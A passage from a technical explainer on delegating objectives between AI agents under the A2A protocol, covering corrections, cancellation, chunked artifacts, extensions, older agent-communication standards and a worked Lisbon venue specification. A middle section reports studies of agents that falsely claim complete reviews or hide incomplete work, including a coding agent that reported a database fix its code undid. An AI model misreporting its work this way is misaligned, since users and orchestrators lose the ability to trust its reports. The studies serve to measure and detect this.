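The orchestrator can't easily find out whether a correction has taken effect. The agent may reply with a task in the "working" state whether it has adopted the new cap or only stored the message. It might also accept the correction and complete the task one second later with a list of hotels compiled under the old cap. No field in the result identifies which instruction the agent followed. The orchestrator is better off if the correction arrives one second after completion, because the agent must then return an `UnsupportedOperationError`,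 which shows that the correction came too late.

When a careful orchestrator repeats the objective, it would also write that the new version replaces all earlier ones and ask the agent to state which cap it is using. This convention works only if the receiving agent follows it.

### New tasks for finished work

If the search has already ended, the orchestrator has to open a new task. *Life of a Task*, a guide from the A2A project, explains that a task in a terminal state can't restart. This rule gives clients a fixed record in which each result belongs to one request, and developers don't have to decide whether to restart an old task or create a new one.

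In the guide's example, a client asks for an image of a sailboat on the ocean and receives a completed task. The client then asks the agent to make the sailboat red, in a message that has the same `contextId` and lists the earlier task in `referenceTaskIds`. The agent returns a second task with a new image, which has the same file name but a new artifact identifier. The first task is unchanged.

The second request is one sentence about the colour, and the ocean appears only in the first. Likewise, the dates, the wheelchairs and the ban on naming the client would appear only in the first Lisbon task if the orchestrator opened a second one containing just the new cap.

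The `referenceTaskIds` field contains only identifiers, so a program can't tell from it how the tasks are related. Another example in the guide begins with a flight to Helsinki, followed by a hotel and a snowmobile trip that both depend on the flight. A client could list the flight's task in the field for both, just as it listed the first sailboat's task for the red one. But the hotel is an addition to the flight, while the red sailboat replaces the earlier one.

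After a second Lisbon search, the record would contain two completed tasks, each with a list of hotels, and one list would be for a budget that no longer applies. The guide makes the client responsible for tracking which version of a result is current, because the client decides what is acceptable. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means another program reading the events company's records could book from the wrong list.

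### The cancel request

To cancel a task, the orchestrator sends a `CancelTask` request with the task's identifier and, optionally, a map of metadata. The only other field is for routing, so the request has no typed field for explaining the cancellation. An example from AG2, a framework for building agents, puts the explanation in the metadata under the key `reason`, with the value "operator override", and the server forwards it to its own cancellation code. Another company's agent may not look for that key. In an older form of the operation, documented in Google Cloud's *Method*, the request body had to be empty, so a client couldn't put a reason there.

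The specification requires the agent only to try to cancel the task. The agent may already have finished, or it may be unable to stop at that stage, much as with MCP's tasks. In either case, the orchestrator should receive the task with its updated state, or an error.

Cancellation is idempotent, which means that repeated requests have the same effect as a single one. The replies can differ, though. If the first reply goes missing and the orchestrator tries again, it might receive:

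- the cancelled task
- a `TaskNotCancelableError`, because the task has already ended
- a `TaskNotFoundError`, because the agent has deleted the cancelled task

`TaskNotCancelableError` applies to completed, failed and cancelled tasks, so the orchestrator has to fetch the task to find out whether there is now a booking.

### What a cancelled task may still be doing

Even a reply with the state "canceled" doesn't prove that the work has stopped. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, in the documentation for the agent framework Agno, the status "acknowledges cancellation intent", and an active worker may still be running. But "canceled" is a terminal state in the A2A state machine, so an orchestrator that relies on the specification alone would treat the task as finished.

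a2akit's *Cancellation*, which documents a software library for A2A servers, shows how this can happen. A cancel request sets a flag, and the code doing the work is supposed to check the flag at convenient points. In the library's sample code, it does so before each of 100 steps. If the code doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the server changes the stored state to "canceled" anyway. The documented sequence then cleans up the channels for updates and cancellation signals, but includes no step that halts the code. There is a good reason for going through the flag even when a task hasn't started: otherwise two parts of the server could write to the same task at once.

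The library also lets the worker choose how a cancelled task ends. The sample code sets the task's status to "failed" with the text "Cancelled by user", and the documentation suggests "completed" if the worker is meant to save partial results. If the events company's agent followed this suggestion, the orchestrator could cancel the Lisbon search after two of ten hotels had replied and get back a task marked "completed" with two quotes. The specification doesn't say whether an agent should keep, discard or label the partial output of a cancelled task.

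Subtasks are another problem, because a cancel request names one task and has no option to include work that the receiving agent has delegated. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, describes a chain in which each broker generates its own task and context identifiers for the agent that called it. The first broker keeps a table matching its identifiers to the second broker's, which the original client never sees. In such a chain, the Lisbon orchestrator can cancel its task with the events company, but it depends on the company's software to pass the cancellation on to a hotel's agent.

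### A deposit paid one second earlier

Suppose the user has approved a venue, and the events company's agent pays the hotel a 1,000-euro deposit at 10:00:00. The user then changes their mind, and the cancel request arrives at 10:00:01. The orchestrator could receive any of several replies.

| Reply | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A task with the state `CANCELED` | The agent stopped after paying, or it has noted the request and is still working on the booking |
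| A task with the state `FAILED` | The agent stopped after paying and recorded the cancellation as a failure |
| A task with the state `COMPLETED` | The agent finished the booking first, or it ended early and saved what it had |
| `TaskNotCancelableError` | The task had already ended when the request arrived |

The hotel has the deposit in every case, and no typed field in the reply records it. The agent might attach a receipt or describe the payment in its status message, but it doesn't have to. An orchestrator that sees `CANCELED` and tells the user "the booking is cancelled" may therefore be wrong about both the booking and the money.

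Implementations also differ in how they handle a task that finishes before the cancellation request arrives. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for a data company's command-line tool, says that if the agent has already finished, the user gets the terminal state back unchanged. AG2 tells developers to expect an error instead. An orchestrator that works with many companies has to handle both responses.

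A2A has no operation for undoing an action. To recover the deposit, the orchestrator has to open a new task, perhaps referencing the cancelled one, and ask the agent to request a refund. The amount refunded depends on the hotel's terms. A protocol can't realistically be expected to reverse a payment, but A2A could have required agents to list the actions that a cancelled task had already completed. Without such a rule, the orchestrator's safest course is to ask the agent for that list before telling the user anything.

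### Artifacts and their delivery in pieces

Agents should return the results of a task as artifacts. An artifact has an identifier and at least one part, and may also have a name, a description and metadata. Its parts can be of the same four kinds as a message's parts. The specification recommends that agents not use messages for results. If the events company's agent names the best hotel only in a closing message and leaves that message out of the history, the orchestrator won't find the name the next day.

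A long artifact can arrive in chunks. When an update has `append` set to true, the client adds its content to an artifact it has already received, and `lastChunk` marks the final chunk. For example, the first chunk of the Lisbon quotes might contain six hotels, the second four more, and the third a note that all prices exclude VAT.

The updates have no typed field for a chunk number, total count or checksum, and Lotfi and colleagues list chunk integrity among the 11 weaknesses they confirmed. A stream must at least keep its updates in order. With push notifications, the agent may deliver the same update twice. The specification advises clients to handle duplicates safely, but a repeated chunk with `append` looks the same as a new chunk with identical content, so the orchestrator might list four hotels twice.

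A missing chunk matters more. The `lastChunk` marker is part of the update, not the artifact, so if the orchestrator fetches the task later, it can't tell from the artifact's own fields whether it has the whole list. Without the third chunk, a hall at 4,800 euros would appear to meet the new cap even if VAT took it over 5,000.

### "Completed" as the agent's own report

The core protocol has no acceptance test and no operation for a client to accept a result. According to *Life of a Task*, the client decides what counts as acceptable and can turn down a new version, but A2A provides no place to record that decision. The `REJECTED` state records only that the receiving agent declined the work. If the Lisbon user finds all the hotels unsuitable, the task remains "completed", and the orchestrator can only open a new task.

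The receiving agent's software sets this state itself. In the sample server that Ghumare reproduces, the code passes the request to the agent, puts the reply into an artifact without checking it, and marks the task as completed with the text "Done!". If the model replied "Sorry, I couldn't find any venues", the task would still be marked as completed, with that reply as its artifact. A commercial agent may well check its results first, but the client can't see whether it does.

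Two studies from late 2026 suggest that such reports deserve little trust. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every job was feasible, and all its files fitted into the model's working memory. A program checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file if the agent had read even one distinctive line. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

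In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading. It either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention that the review was incomplete (27.5%). The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the two model families the team compared, more capable models were not more honest. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file.

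The team also tested delegation in another 1,200 runs with six of the models. Agents that had to use subagents covered more files. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, omitted this fact. An orchestrator that gathers reports from several agents may therefore do more of the work without giving the user a more honest account of it.

The team designed these jobs to be demanding, after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to agents in general. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents instead. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a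 user challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. One agent reported that it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The user found out only when the same errors came back.

Both studies cover coding agents that report to people, and neither tested A2A. Still, an agent searching for venues could also skip part of the work and report success, and the Lisbon orchestrator would have less evidence than the researchers did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that judges whether a report is faithful by comparing each claim with the record of what the agent did before writing it. The detector's macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93%, about 13 points better than a simple prompt to the same model. Under A2A's principle of opaque execution, the events company doesn't have to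 share such a record. The orchestrator may have only a list of quotes and the agent's statement that it asked every hotel about step-free access.

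## Designing fields for goals and constraints

Two companies that want to put more of the objective in a checkable form have to agree between themselves on the fields. In A2A, they can put these fields in data parts or metadata, and they can use an extension, which is a published agreement about what the data parts and metadata contain.

It is usually better to put an objective in a data part than in metadata, because a data part belongs to the message's content. If the events company's software passes only the parts of a message to its model, a price cap in the metadata will never reach the model.

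### How an extension works

Anyone can define and publish an extension. *Extensions in A2A*, the project's guide, recommends hosting the extension's specification at the web address that identifies it. Some extensions only add information to the agent card, such as details of GDPR compliance, and others add new operations. An objective needs a *profile* extension, which narrows what messages may contain, for example by requiring a data part that follows a particular schema.

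Extensions can't add fields to A2A's core objects or values to its fixed lists, so a `deadline` still can't go next to `parts`, and the two companies can't create a task state called "awaiting approval". They can only annotate an existing state in the metadata. In the guide's example, a task's state is "working", and a metadata key indicates that it is generating an image.

Suppose the events company publishes an extension for objectives. Its agent card could declare it like this, with a placeholder as the identifier:

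```json
{
  "capabilities": {
    "extensions": [
      {
        "uri": "urn:example:objective:v1",
        "description": "Goals, constraints and approval rules for bookings.",
        "required": true
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Extensions are inactive by default. To activate this one, the orchestrator adds a header to its request:

```
A2A-Extensions: urn:example:objective:v1
```

The agent's response should use the same header to list the extensions it has activated. Because the card sets `required` to true, the agent must return an `ExtensionSupportRequiredError` to any client that leaves the identifier out. The guide advises developers to use this flag sparingly, since it excludes every client that doesn't support the extension.

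Only the receiving agent can set the flag. If the orchestrator requests an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent can ignore the request and start work anyway. Similarly, under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that knows only version 1 of an optional extension must not apply it to a request for version 2, and should proceed without the extension. This stops the agent from misreading new fields under old rules, but the agent may then work without any of the typed constraints.

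The orchestrator should therefore read the card before it sends a message and check the header of the response. That header is only recommended, not required, and with a blocking call it normally arrives after the task has ended or stopped for input. It is safer to include the user's words as text in the same message, so that an agent without the extension still receives the objective.

The published extensions tend to be narrow. Twilio, a communications company, built one for reporting how quickly an agent responds, according to Google's *A2A Extensions*. *A2A Extension for AP2* connects A2A to a payments protocol whose signed mandates record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. None of the four examples in the project's guide is a general format for objectives.

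### What declared support shows

If the response lists the objective extension, the orchestrator knows that the agent's software recognised the identifier and that both sides share a format, but not whether the agent will obey the approval rule. The events company's program could read the price cap correctly but store it in a database that its model never queries. Forwarding the privacy preference in Kochar and colleagues' prototype didn't prove compliance either.

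The events company has the opposite problem, because a client can pass the check for a required extension by listing the identifier, even if its data is nonsense. A field that reads `"approved": true`, for example, doesn't prove that anyone gave approval. According to the guide, developers should therefore validate all extension data and treat it as untrusted.

### Slots in the Contract Net

Researchers were designing fields for delegated tasks long before A2A. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share work through bidding. A computer with a task to delegate acts as the manager and announces the task. Other computers submit bids, and the manager awards the contract to one or more of them. The announcement has four main slots, which Smith illustrates with a network of sensors that tracks vehicles.

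| Slot | In Smith's sensor network | For the Lisbon search |
|---|---|---|
| Task abstraction | A "signal" task, with the manager's position | Find a workshop venue in Lisbon |
| Eligibility specification | The bidder must have a sensor and be in area A | The agent must cover Lisbon |
| Bid specification | The bidder's position, and the name and type of each sensor | The agent's fee and the number of venues it can contact |
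| Expiration time | 17:30 GMT on 28 February 1979 | Noon on Friday |

These slots help the manager choose a contractor. The eligibility slot describes the bidder and the expiration time is the deadline for bids, so neither specifies the result or when the work is due. The Lisbon user's price cap would fit better in the later award message, which has a slot for the task specification. Smith defines that slot as the data the contractor needs to begin, but doesn't divide it into a goal, constraints and a test of success.

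The protocol fixed the kind of information in each slot, but Smith left users to decide the actual content, which he called a "difficult task". His simulation, CNET, supplied a simple language of objects, attributes and values with a few general terms, such as TASK and TYPE, but users had to add words like SENSOR themselves. Two companies that write an A2A extension must likewise define a term like "step-free" themselves.

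Smith also explained why the announcement briefly described the task instead of giving its priority as a number. A number would work only if all the computers agreed on what makes a task important and importance had a single dimension. The Lisbon user cares about both location and price, so a field such as `"station_priority": 7` would omit how much more the user would pay for a better location.

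Some of Smith's messages do more than their A2A counterparts. A bidder can state what it would need if it won the contract, such as a particular program. A computer that refuses a contract awarded without a tender gives its reason in a dedicated slot. A termination message ends the contract and all its outstanding subcontracts, whereas an A2A cancel request names one task. But Smith's computers all belonged to one cooperative system, so a contractor had no commercial reason to keep working after a termination message.

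### Requests and cancellations in FIPA

While Smith defined slots, FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined what the sender of a message must believe and intend. Its standard has 22 types of message, called communicative acts. Suppose that *i* is the orchestrator, *j* is the events company's agent, and *a* is the action of reserving a hall. A request then has this definition:

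```
<i, request(j, a)>
  preconditions:    FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  intended effect:  Done(a)
```

B stands for belief, I for intention, and Done(a) means that the action has just taken place. The orchestrator must believe that the events company's agent is the one to make the reservation, and must not believe that the agent already intends to do so. The first term adds any conditions that the action places on the orchestrator's state of mind. The intended effect is that the agent reserves the hall, though FIPA warns that the sender can't assume this will happen.

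To cancel is to contradict the belief that an earlier request created:

```
<i, cancel(j, a)>
  preconditions:    ¬I_i Done(a) ∧ B_i (B_j I_i Done(a) ∨ U_j I_i Done(a))
  intended effect:  B_j ¬I_i Done(a)
```

Here U means that an agent is uncertain but thinks something more likely than not. The orchestrator no longer intends the reservation but thinks the other agent believes, or at least suspects, that it still does. The message is meant to correct this, but it does not tell the agent to stop. For that, the orchestrator has to send a separate request, which the agent is free to ignore.

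For the 1,000-euro deposit, the orchestrator would therefore send a cancel message to withdraw its wish for the hall and two requests, one to stop the booking and one to recover the money. With A2A's `CancelTask`, it could only request that the task end. FIPA's version makes the sender's wishes much clearer but gives the sender no more power over the result.

FIPA also has a message type that suits the approval rule. An agent sends an `agree` message to say that it intends to perform an action, but not until a stated condition is true. The events company's agent could agree to sign the contract once the user has approved it. In A2A, an agent can express this kind of conditional agreement only in message content.

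Even in FIPA, the action is in the message's content. The standard's example request contains the line `open "db.txt" for input`, with a label naming the programming language. Messages can also name the vocabulary that defines their terms, which helps the receiving agent interpret the content but doesn't divide an objective into its parts.

### Why nobody could test for intentions

A standard needs a way to check whether a program follows it. The form of a FIPA message is easy to check, but its meaning depends on what the sender believes and intends. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute such mental states to a program, so nobody could verify that it conformed. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, raised a similar objection for agents from different makers.

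Three years after Wooldridge's paper, the FIPA standard still described conformance testing as an unsolved problem. FIPA explained that an agent's goal might be an explicit entry in its data or implicit in the "call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program. An inspector would not know where to look for an implicit goal.

The standard also gives two different definitions of `request`. In the main text, the sender must not believe that the other agent already intends the action. In the annex, the sender must believe that the other agent does *not* have the action as a persistent goal. An orchestrator that has no idea what the events company is planning may send a request under the first definition but not under the second, so a conformance test would have to use one or the other.

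Wooldridge instead defined knowledge by the states of a program. A program knows a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole system in which the program's own state is the same. If the events company's variable `approved` can be 1 only after the user has approved, then the program knows of the approval whenever `approved` is 1. Someone with the code can prove this. Wooldridge's language also has a message for promising not to take an action until a condition is true, which would suit the approval rule.

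The proof requires the code, however, and A2A's principle of opaque execution lets the events company keep its code private. Such a proof is also much harder to give for a language model than for a program with a few named variables. A field for the approval rule is therefore more useful if it refers to events both companies can observe, such as a signature and a recorded approval, than if it refers to what the agent intends.

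### AutoSwarm's conditions for handing over work

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, October 2026) describes a design that gives more space to the expected result. It organises a team of agents around *task units*, each of which binds a goal to one responsible agent, an expected result and the conditions for handing that result over. Each unit also records the larger objective it serves and the agent that supervises it.

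A result is accepted only if it meets the unit's requirements for output and evidence and a reviewer, normally the supervising agent, approves it. Some units can skip the separate review. A unit may end in success, failure or cancellation, but its result isn't available to others until it is accepted, and work that depends on it can't start before then. A2A's core protocol has no acceptance step.

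When requirements change, AutoSwarm also invalidates any earlier acceptance and sends the existing result back for assessment. If the Lisbon user lowered the price cap from 6,000 to 5,000 euros, a shortlist that had already passed would need another check.

To find out which parts of the design matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran each version once on 117 crafting puzzles from a Minecraft simulator. In 20 of the puzzles, the right answer was that the goal was impossible.

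| Version | Puzzles solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoSwarm | 87 | 74.4% |
| Without specified outputs, evidence and acceptance criteria | 82 | 70.1% |
| Without supervisory review | 72 | 61.5% |
| One agent (Codex), same model | 71 | 60.7% |

The agents solved five fewer puzzles without the written specifications, which could easily be chance in a single run, and 15 fewer without the review. They kept their goals in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an objective is missing. It suggests that acceptance criteria aren't of much use unless somebody checks the result against them. Whether this carries over to A2A is less certain, because AutoSwarm's agents share one record of the work, while the Lisbon orchestrator and the events company have separate records and interests.

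### Characteristics of a delegated task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as splitting up work and transferring authority and responsibility, with clear boundaries and clear intent. Its framework lists 11 characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task needs) and subjectivity.

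A2A's task object has no typed field for any of the framework's 11 characteristics. An MCP tool can cover some of them with typed arguments, but an MCP task's lifetime field sets how long the server keeps the task, not how long the work should take. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't prove that agents would do better with 11 more fields, but several of the characteristics would change how an agent should treat the Lisbon request.

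Reversibility is the clearest case. Tomašev and colleagues would put stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an external email. A draft can still be changed, but an email that tells a hotel the client's name can't be taken back. The agent therefore has to apply the confidentiality rule before sending each message, because checking the finished shortlist would be too late.

A task's acceptance test depends partly on how verifiable and how subjective the task is. A program can check a price against a cap, but a request for "a pleasant room" would need a person to specify what they want and respond to suggestions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated feedback for highly subjective tasks.

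They also describe a risk in long chains of delegation. An agent has a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions it carries out without question. If each agent in the chain passes on a slightly wrong request because it violates no safety rule, the error spreads. Their training may also make agents reluctant to challenge an instruction. They propose that agents recognise when a harmless request is too ambiguous in its context, and then challenge the delegating agent or ask for human verification. A task specification can help by stating which questions are open, so that the receiving agent doesn't have to discover them.

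### A specification for the Lisbon request

The following constructed example applies these ideas to the Lisbon request. The orchestrator would send it in a data part under the objective extension.

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "replaces": null,
  "originalRequest": {
    "author": "end_user",
    "text": "Find a venue in Lisbon for a two-day workshop for 40 people on 12 and 13 March 2027. It must cost at most 6,000 euros in total and have step-free access. Choose one near the station if that costs no more than 10% extra. Don't sign anything before I approve it, and don't name the client. Some of the guests use wheelchairs."
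  },
  "goal": { "action": "find_venue", "event": "workshop" },
  "purpose": "Some of the guests use wheelchairs.",
  "hardConstraints": [
    { "id": "city", "field": "venue.city", "test": "equals", "value": "Lisbon" },
    { "id": "dates", "field": "quote.dates", "test": "includes_all",
      "value": ["2027-03-12", "2027-03-13"] },
    { "id": "capacity", "field": "venue.capacity", "test": "at_least", "value": 40 },
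    { "id": "price", "field": "quote.total_eur", "test": "at_most", "value": 6000 },
    { "id": "access", "field": "venue.step_free_areas", "test": "includes_all",
      "value": ["entrance", "meeting_room", "toilet"] }
  ],
  "preferences": [
    { "id": "station", "field": "venue.minutes_on_foot_to_station",
      "test": "at_most", "value": 10,
      "maxExtraPercent": 10, "comparedWith": "cheapest_passing_quote" }
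  ],
  "conductRules": [
    { "id": "approval",
      "forbidden": ["sign_contract", "accept_offer", "pay_deposit"],
      "until": "approval_recorded", "approver": "end_user",
      "approvalCovers": ["venue", "dates", "total_eur"] },
    { "id": "confidentiality",
      "forbidden": ["disclose_name_of_users_client"], "until": null }
  ],
  "acceptance": {
    "deliverable": "list_of_quotes",
    "conditions": ["all_hard_constraints_pass", "written_quote_attached",
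                   "access_confirmed_in_writing"],
    "ifNoVenueQualifies": "complete_with_empty_list_and_reasons",
    "decidedBy": "end_user"
  },
  "precedence": {
    "order": ["conductRules", "hardConstraints", "preferences", "purpose"],
    "fieldsContradictOriginal": "pause_and_ask",
    "newInstructions": "highest_version_applies"
  },
  "assumptions": [
    "The total includes VAT and compulsory fees.",
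    "Near the station means at most ten minutes on foot.",
    "The 10% is relative to the cheapest venue that passes every hard constraint.",
    "Step-free access includes the toilet."
  ],
  "openQuestions": ["Which station does the user mean?"]
}
```

Each hard constraint is a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. The program takes the named field from a quote and uses the specified test to compare it with the specified value. A requirement manifest would also attach a quotation from the request to every predicate. The other parts are fixed choices from a list, quotations or prose.

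| Part | Form | What the conversion loses or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed choice | What kind of workshop it is, and so whether it needs tables or smaller rooms |
| City | Predicate | Other names for the same place: the test rejects "Lisboa" |
| Dates | Predicate | Very little, though the user may need the room the evening before |
| Headcount | Predicate | The layout: a room for 40 people standing may not hold 40 at tables |
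| Price cap | Predicate | The vagueness of "in total", which the orchestrator settled itself |
| Step-free access | Predicate | Anything missing from the list, such as the width of the lift |
| Station preference | Predicate with a trade-off | Degrees of nearness: 11 minutes counts as far |
| Approval rule | Fixed choices | The breadth of "anything" |
| Confidentiality rule | Fixed choice | Indirect clues to the client's identity |
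| Test of success | Fixed choices | Nothing, because the user never stated one; the orchestrator wrote it |
| Precedence | Fixed choices | Nothing; this is also an addition |
| Purpose and original wording | Quotations | Nothing, but a program can't check them |
| Assumptions and open questions | Prose | Nothing, but the receiving agent has to interpret them |

The list of assumptions is there because a typed field looks equally authoritative whether the user or the orchestrator chose its value. The user wrote 6,000 euros but never mentioned ten minutes on foot. Walking time is also a questionable measure for guests in wheelchairs, especially in a city as hilly as Lisbon.

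One assumption can affect several fields. Suppose three halls meet all the other constraints:

| Hall | Total price | Minutes from the station | Step-free toilet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 euros | 25 | No |
| B | 5,400 euros | 8 | Yes |
| C | 5,600 euros | 4 | Yes |

If step-free access doesn't have to include the toilet, hall A is the cheapest that passes. A hall near the station may then cost up to 5,500 euros, so B qualifies and C doesn't. If the toilet has to be included, A fails and B becomes the cheapest. The limit then rises to 5,940 euros, so C also qualifies. Including the toilet therefore also increases the amount the agent may spend to be near the station. The user hasn't said how to choose between B and C, which are both near it.

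The approval rule is harder to convert than the price. "Don't sign anything" plausibly covers any step that commits the user, but the specification lists only three actions. A hotel might offer a free hold that turns into a booking after 48 hours, and a program that checks the list would let the agent accept it. A longer list helps, but some hotel will have a procedure that isn't on it, so the agent still needs the original sentence. The `approvalCovers` field improves on the sentence by tying the approval to a particular price. If the hotel raises the price, the agent has to ask again.

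For the confidentiality rule, even the field's name matters, because an agent could read `client_name` as the name of A2A's client, the orchestrator. The simplest protection is for the orchestrator not to send the confidential name. The rule is still useful if the events company already knows the name, or if an attached agenda shows the client's logo.

### Precedence and new versions

The specification now contains the objective twice, once as fields and once in the user's words. If the fields always took precedence, a mistyped cap of 60,000 euros would override the 6,000 that the user wrote. If the user's words always took precedence, the agent would have to interpret the prose every time and the fields would save little work. The example therefore requires the agent to pause and ask when the two versions contradict each other. A program won't detect most contradictions, so a model has to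 compare the versions before the search starts.

The version number tracks changes to the specification. When the user lowers the cap to 5,000 euros, the orchestrator sends the whole specification again as version 2, with `replaces` set to 1. The quotation stays the same, so the orchestrator also has to add the user's correction to `originalRequest`; otherwise the agent will find a contradiction and stop. Because every version is complete, the agent knows that the orchestrator has removed any missing constraint and doesn't have to guess whether to merge the fields. If a delayed copy of version 2 arrives after version 3 has raised the cap to 5,500, a program can use the version number to discard the copy.

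The events company's agent could also put the version number in the metadata of each artifact. The orchestrator could then read which cap the agent reports having used for a list of hotels and send a list labeled version 1 back for checking, as AutoSwarm does with results whose requirements have changed.

If the user writes "Stop contacting hotels!" during the search and the orchestrator forwards this as plain text without a new specification, an agent that accepts only numbered versions would keep contacting them. The extension should therefore let any message pause the work or forbid an action, and require a new version only to loosen a constraint or resume the work.

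## Choosing between typed fields and free text: what the experiments show

Agreeing on an objective extension takes work, so two companies would want to know whether its fields protect the user's constraints better than a careful paragraph does. Several teams ran experiments in 2026 that help answer this, though none used A2A. In the runs described here, the agents lost constraints even though nobody attacked them and they were all trying to do the job.

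"Structure" can mean three different effects, and a typed field may have any of them:

- Prompting: an orchestrator that has to fill in `conductRules` will search the request for such rules. An instruction to keep every restriction can have the same effect.
- Explicitness: the field contains "do not sign before the user approves" and not "take care with contracts". A clear sentence in a free-text handoff is just as explicit.
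- Enforcement: a program refuses to call the signing tool until it finds a recorded approval. For this, the program needs a value that it can read, so prose is rarely enough.

### Rules disappear before facts

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied rules about how an agent may use information, such as the Lisbon user's ban on naming the client. They wrote 36 scenarios from seven areas of work, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each has a short conversation with facts the next agent needs, a sensitive fact it doesn't need, and two remarks that limit what that agent may do with the information. In one, a coordinator may learn that a colleague is unavailable, but not that the colleague is seeing an immigration lawyer.

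One model turned each conversation into a handoff, and a second model judged how well the handoff kept the two rules. A preserved rule scored 1, a paraphrased one 0.75, a weakened one 0.35 and a missing one 0. The rules' survival is the average of these scores, and the team calculated the survival of the necessary facts the same way. The judge agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 sampled items.

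Without a hard length limit, rule survival was 0.95 for GPT-5-mini, 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.92 for Qwen3-32B. A 25-word limit reduced it to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.56, respectively, while fact survival stayed at 0.97 or higher. Under this limit, 25% to 39% of the rules were missing altogether, depending on the model.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain why the models in the experiment tended to drop the conduct rules. The Lisbon request fits into 25 words with both rules included, though without the wheelchairs and the 10% limit: "Two-day workshop venue, Lisbon, 12–13 March 2027, 40 people, at most €6,000, step-free, ideally near the station. No signing before user approval; don't name client."

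One possible explanation is that models treat such rules as commentary. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the label on the same text from "context" to "instructions". Survival changed by at most about 0.07 in either direction, so a more forceful label does not reliably fix the problem.

The experiments also included three handoffs in a row. When the later agents recalled only part of what they had received, rule survival fell by a further 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. The number of leaks didn't rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the secret along with the rule and so couldn't reveal it.

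### Findings lost on the way back

Information can also be lost when a receiving agent reports back. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave agents 100 variants of a bank's checks on new customers. They compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with subagents. When an agent at one stage discovered a fact that required or forbade an action by another agent, a program checked whether the handoffs between them mentioned it.

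When a fact had to cross two handoffs, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts with Qwen2.5-32B, and the orchestrator design lost 22 of 26. With gpt-4.1-mini, they lost only 1 of 30 and 1 of 18. A single agent can't lose facts this way because it has no handoffs. Delegation did help uncover facts, though. With Qwen, the orchestrator design uncovered relevant facts in 27 of the 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent, but it then lost most of them.

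The losses led to opposite mistakes. In some cases the deciding agent wasn't told about a hidden owner and didn't have that person screened. In others it wasn't told that a customer's date of birth and nationality differed from those of a politician with the same name, so it escalated a harmless case. The Lisbon search could also go wrong in both directions. The orchestrator may accept a hall that the guests can't reach if a report omits that the hotel's lift is under repair until April, or reject a good hall if the report mentions the repair but not the hotel's second lift.

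These figures come from small samples, and the models handled only 8 of the 596 cases in the main comparison correctly from start to finish. Li and Wang recommend handoffs with required contents but didn't test them.

### Typed schemas compared with prose

Wang and colleagues tested five forms of handoff. One was a typed schema with separate fields for facts, rules and background. Another was a template with fixed sections but no typed values, and the other three were prose. They also applied all five to 493 records of agents at work from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. The table shows how well the rules survived.

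| Form of handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Free text with a short length cap | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Free text with an instruction to keep the rules | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Template with sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Typed schema | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

On the team's own scenarios, the typed schema did better than plain free text with only one of the three models, and worse than the template and the prose instruction with all three. The scoring slightly understates the schema's performance, because much of its deficit comes from paraphrases, which lose a quarter of a point even if the meaning is intact. At most 4% of the rules were missing entirely from the typed handoffs.

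On the PrivacyLens records, the schema scored 0.73, against 0.47 for free text. But the instruction to keep the rules reached 0.67 without typed fields. Most of the schema's advantage may therefore come from prompting the writer to look for rules, which the instruction also does. Differences in length make this less certain. The typed handoffs were about 30% longer than the original records, while the free-text ones were just over half as long as the originals. The template scored highest, at about two-thirds of the original length.

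In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found only a modest difference between free-text and JSON handoffs with Qwen3-8B. After a free-text handoff, 62.5% of final decisions broke a requirement, compared with 56.2% after a JSON one. Adding a summarising step in between raised the free-text figure to 75.0% but left the JSON figure unchanged.

A typed handoff may therefore be most useful when another agent will shorten it. In the Lisbon case, the orchestrator doesn't know whether the events company's agent will summarise the request for its own agents. That possibility is a reason to send typed fields even if the events company's agent could manage without them.

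### How a stop becomes a caveat

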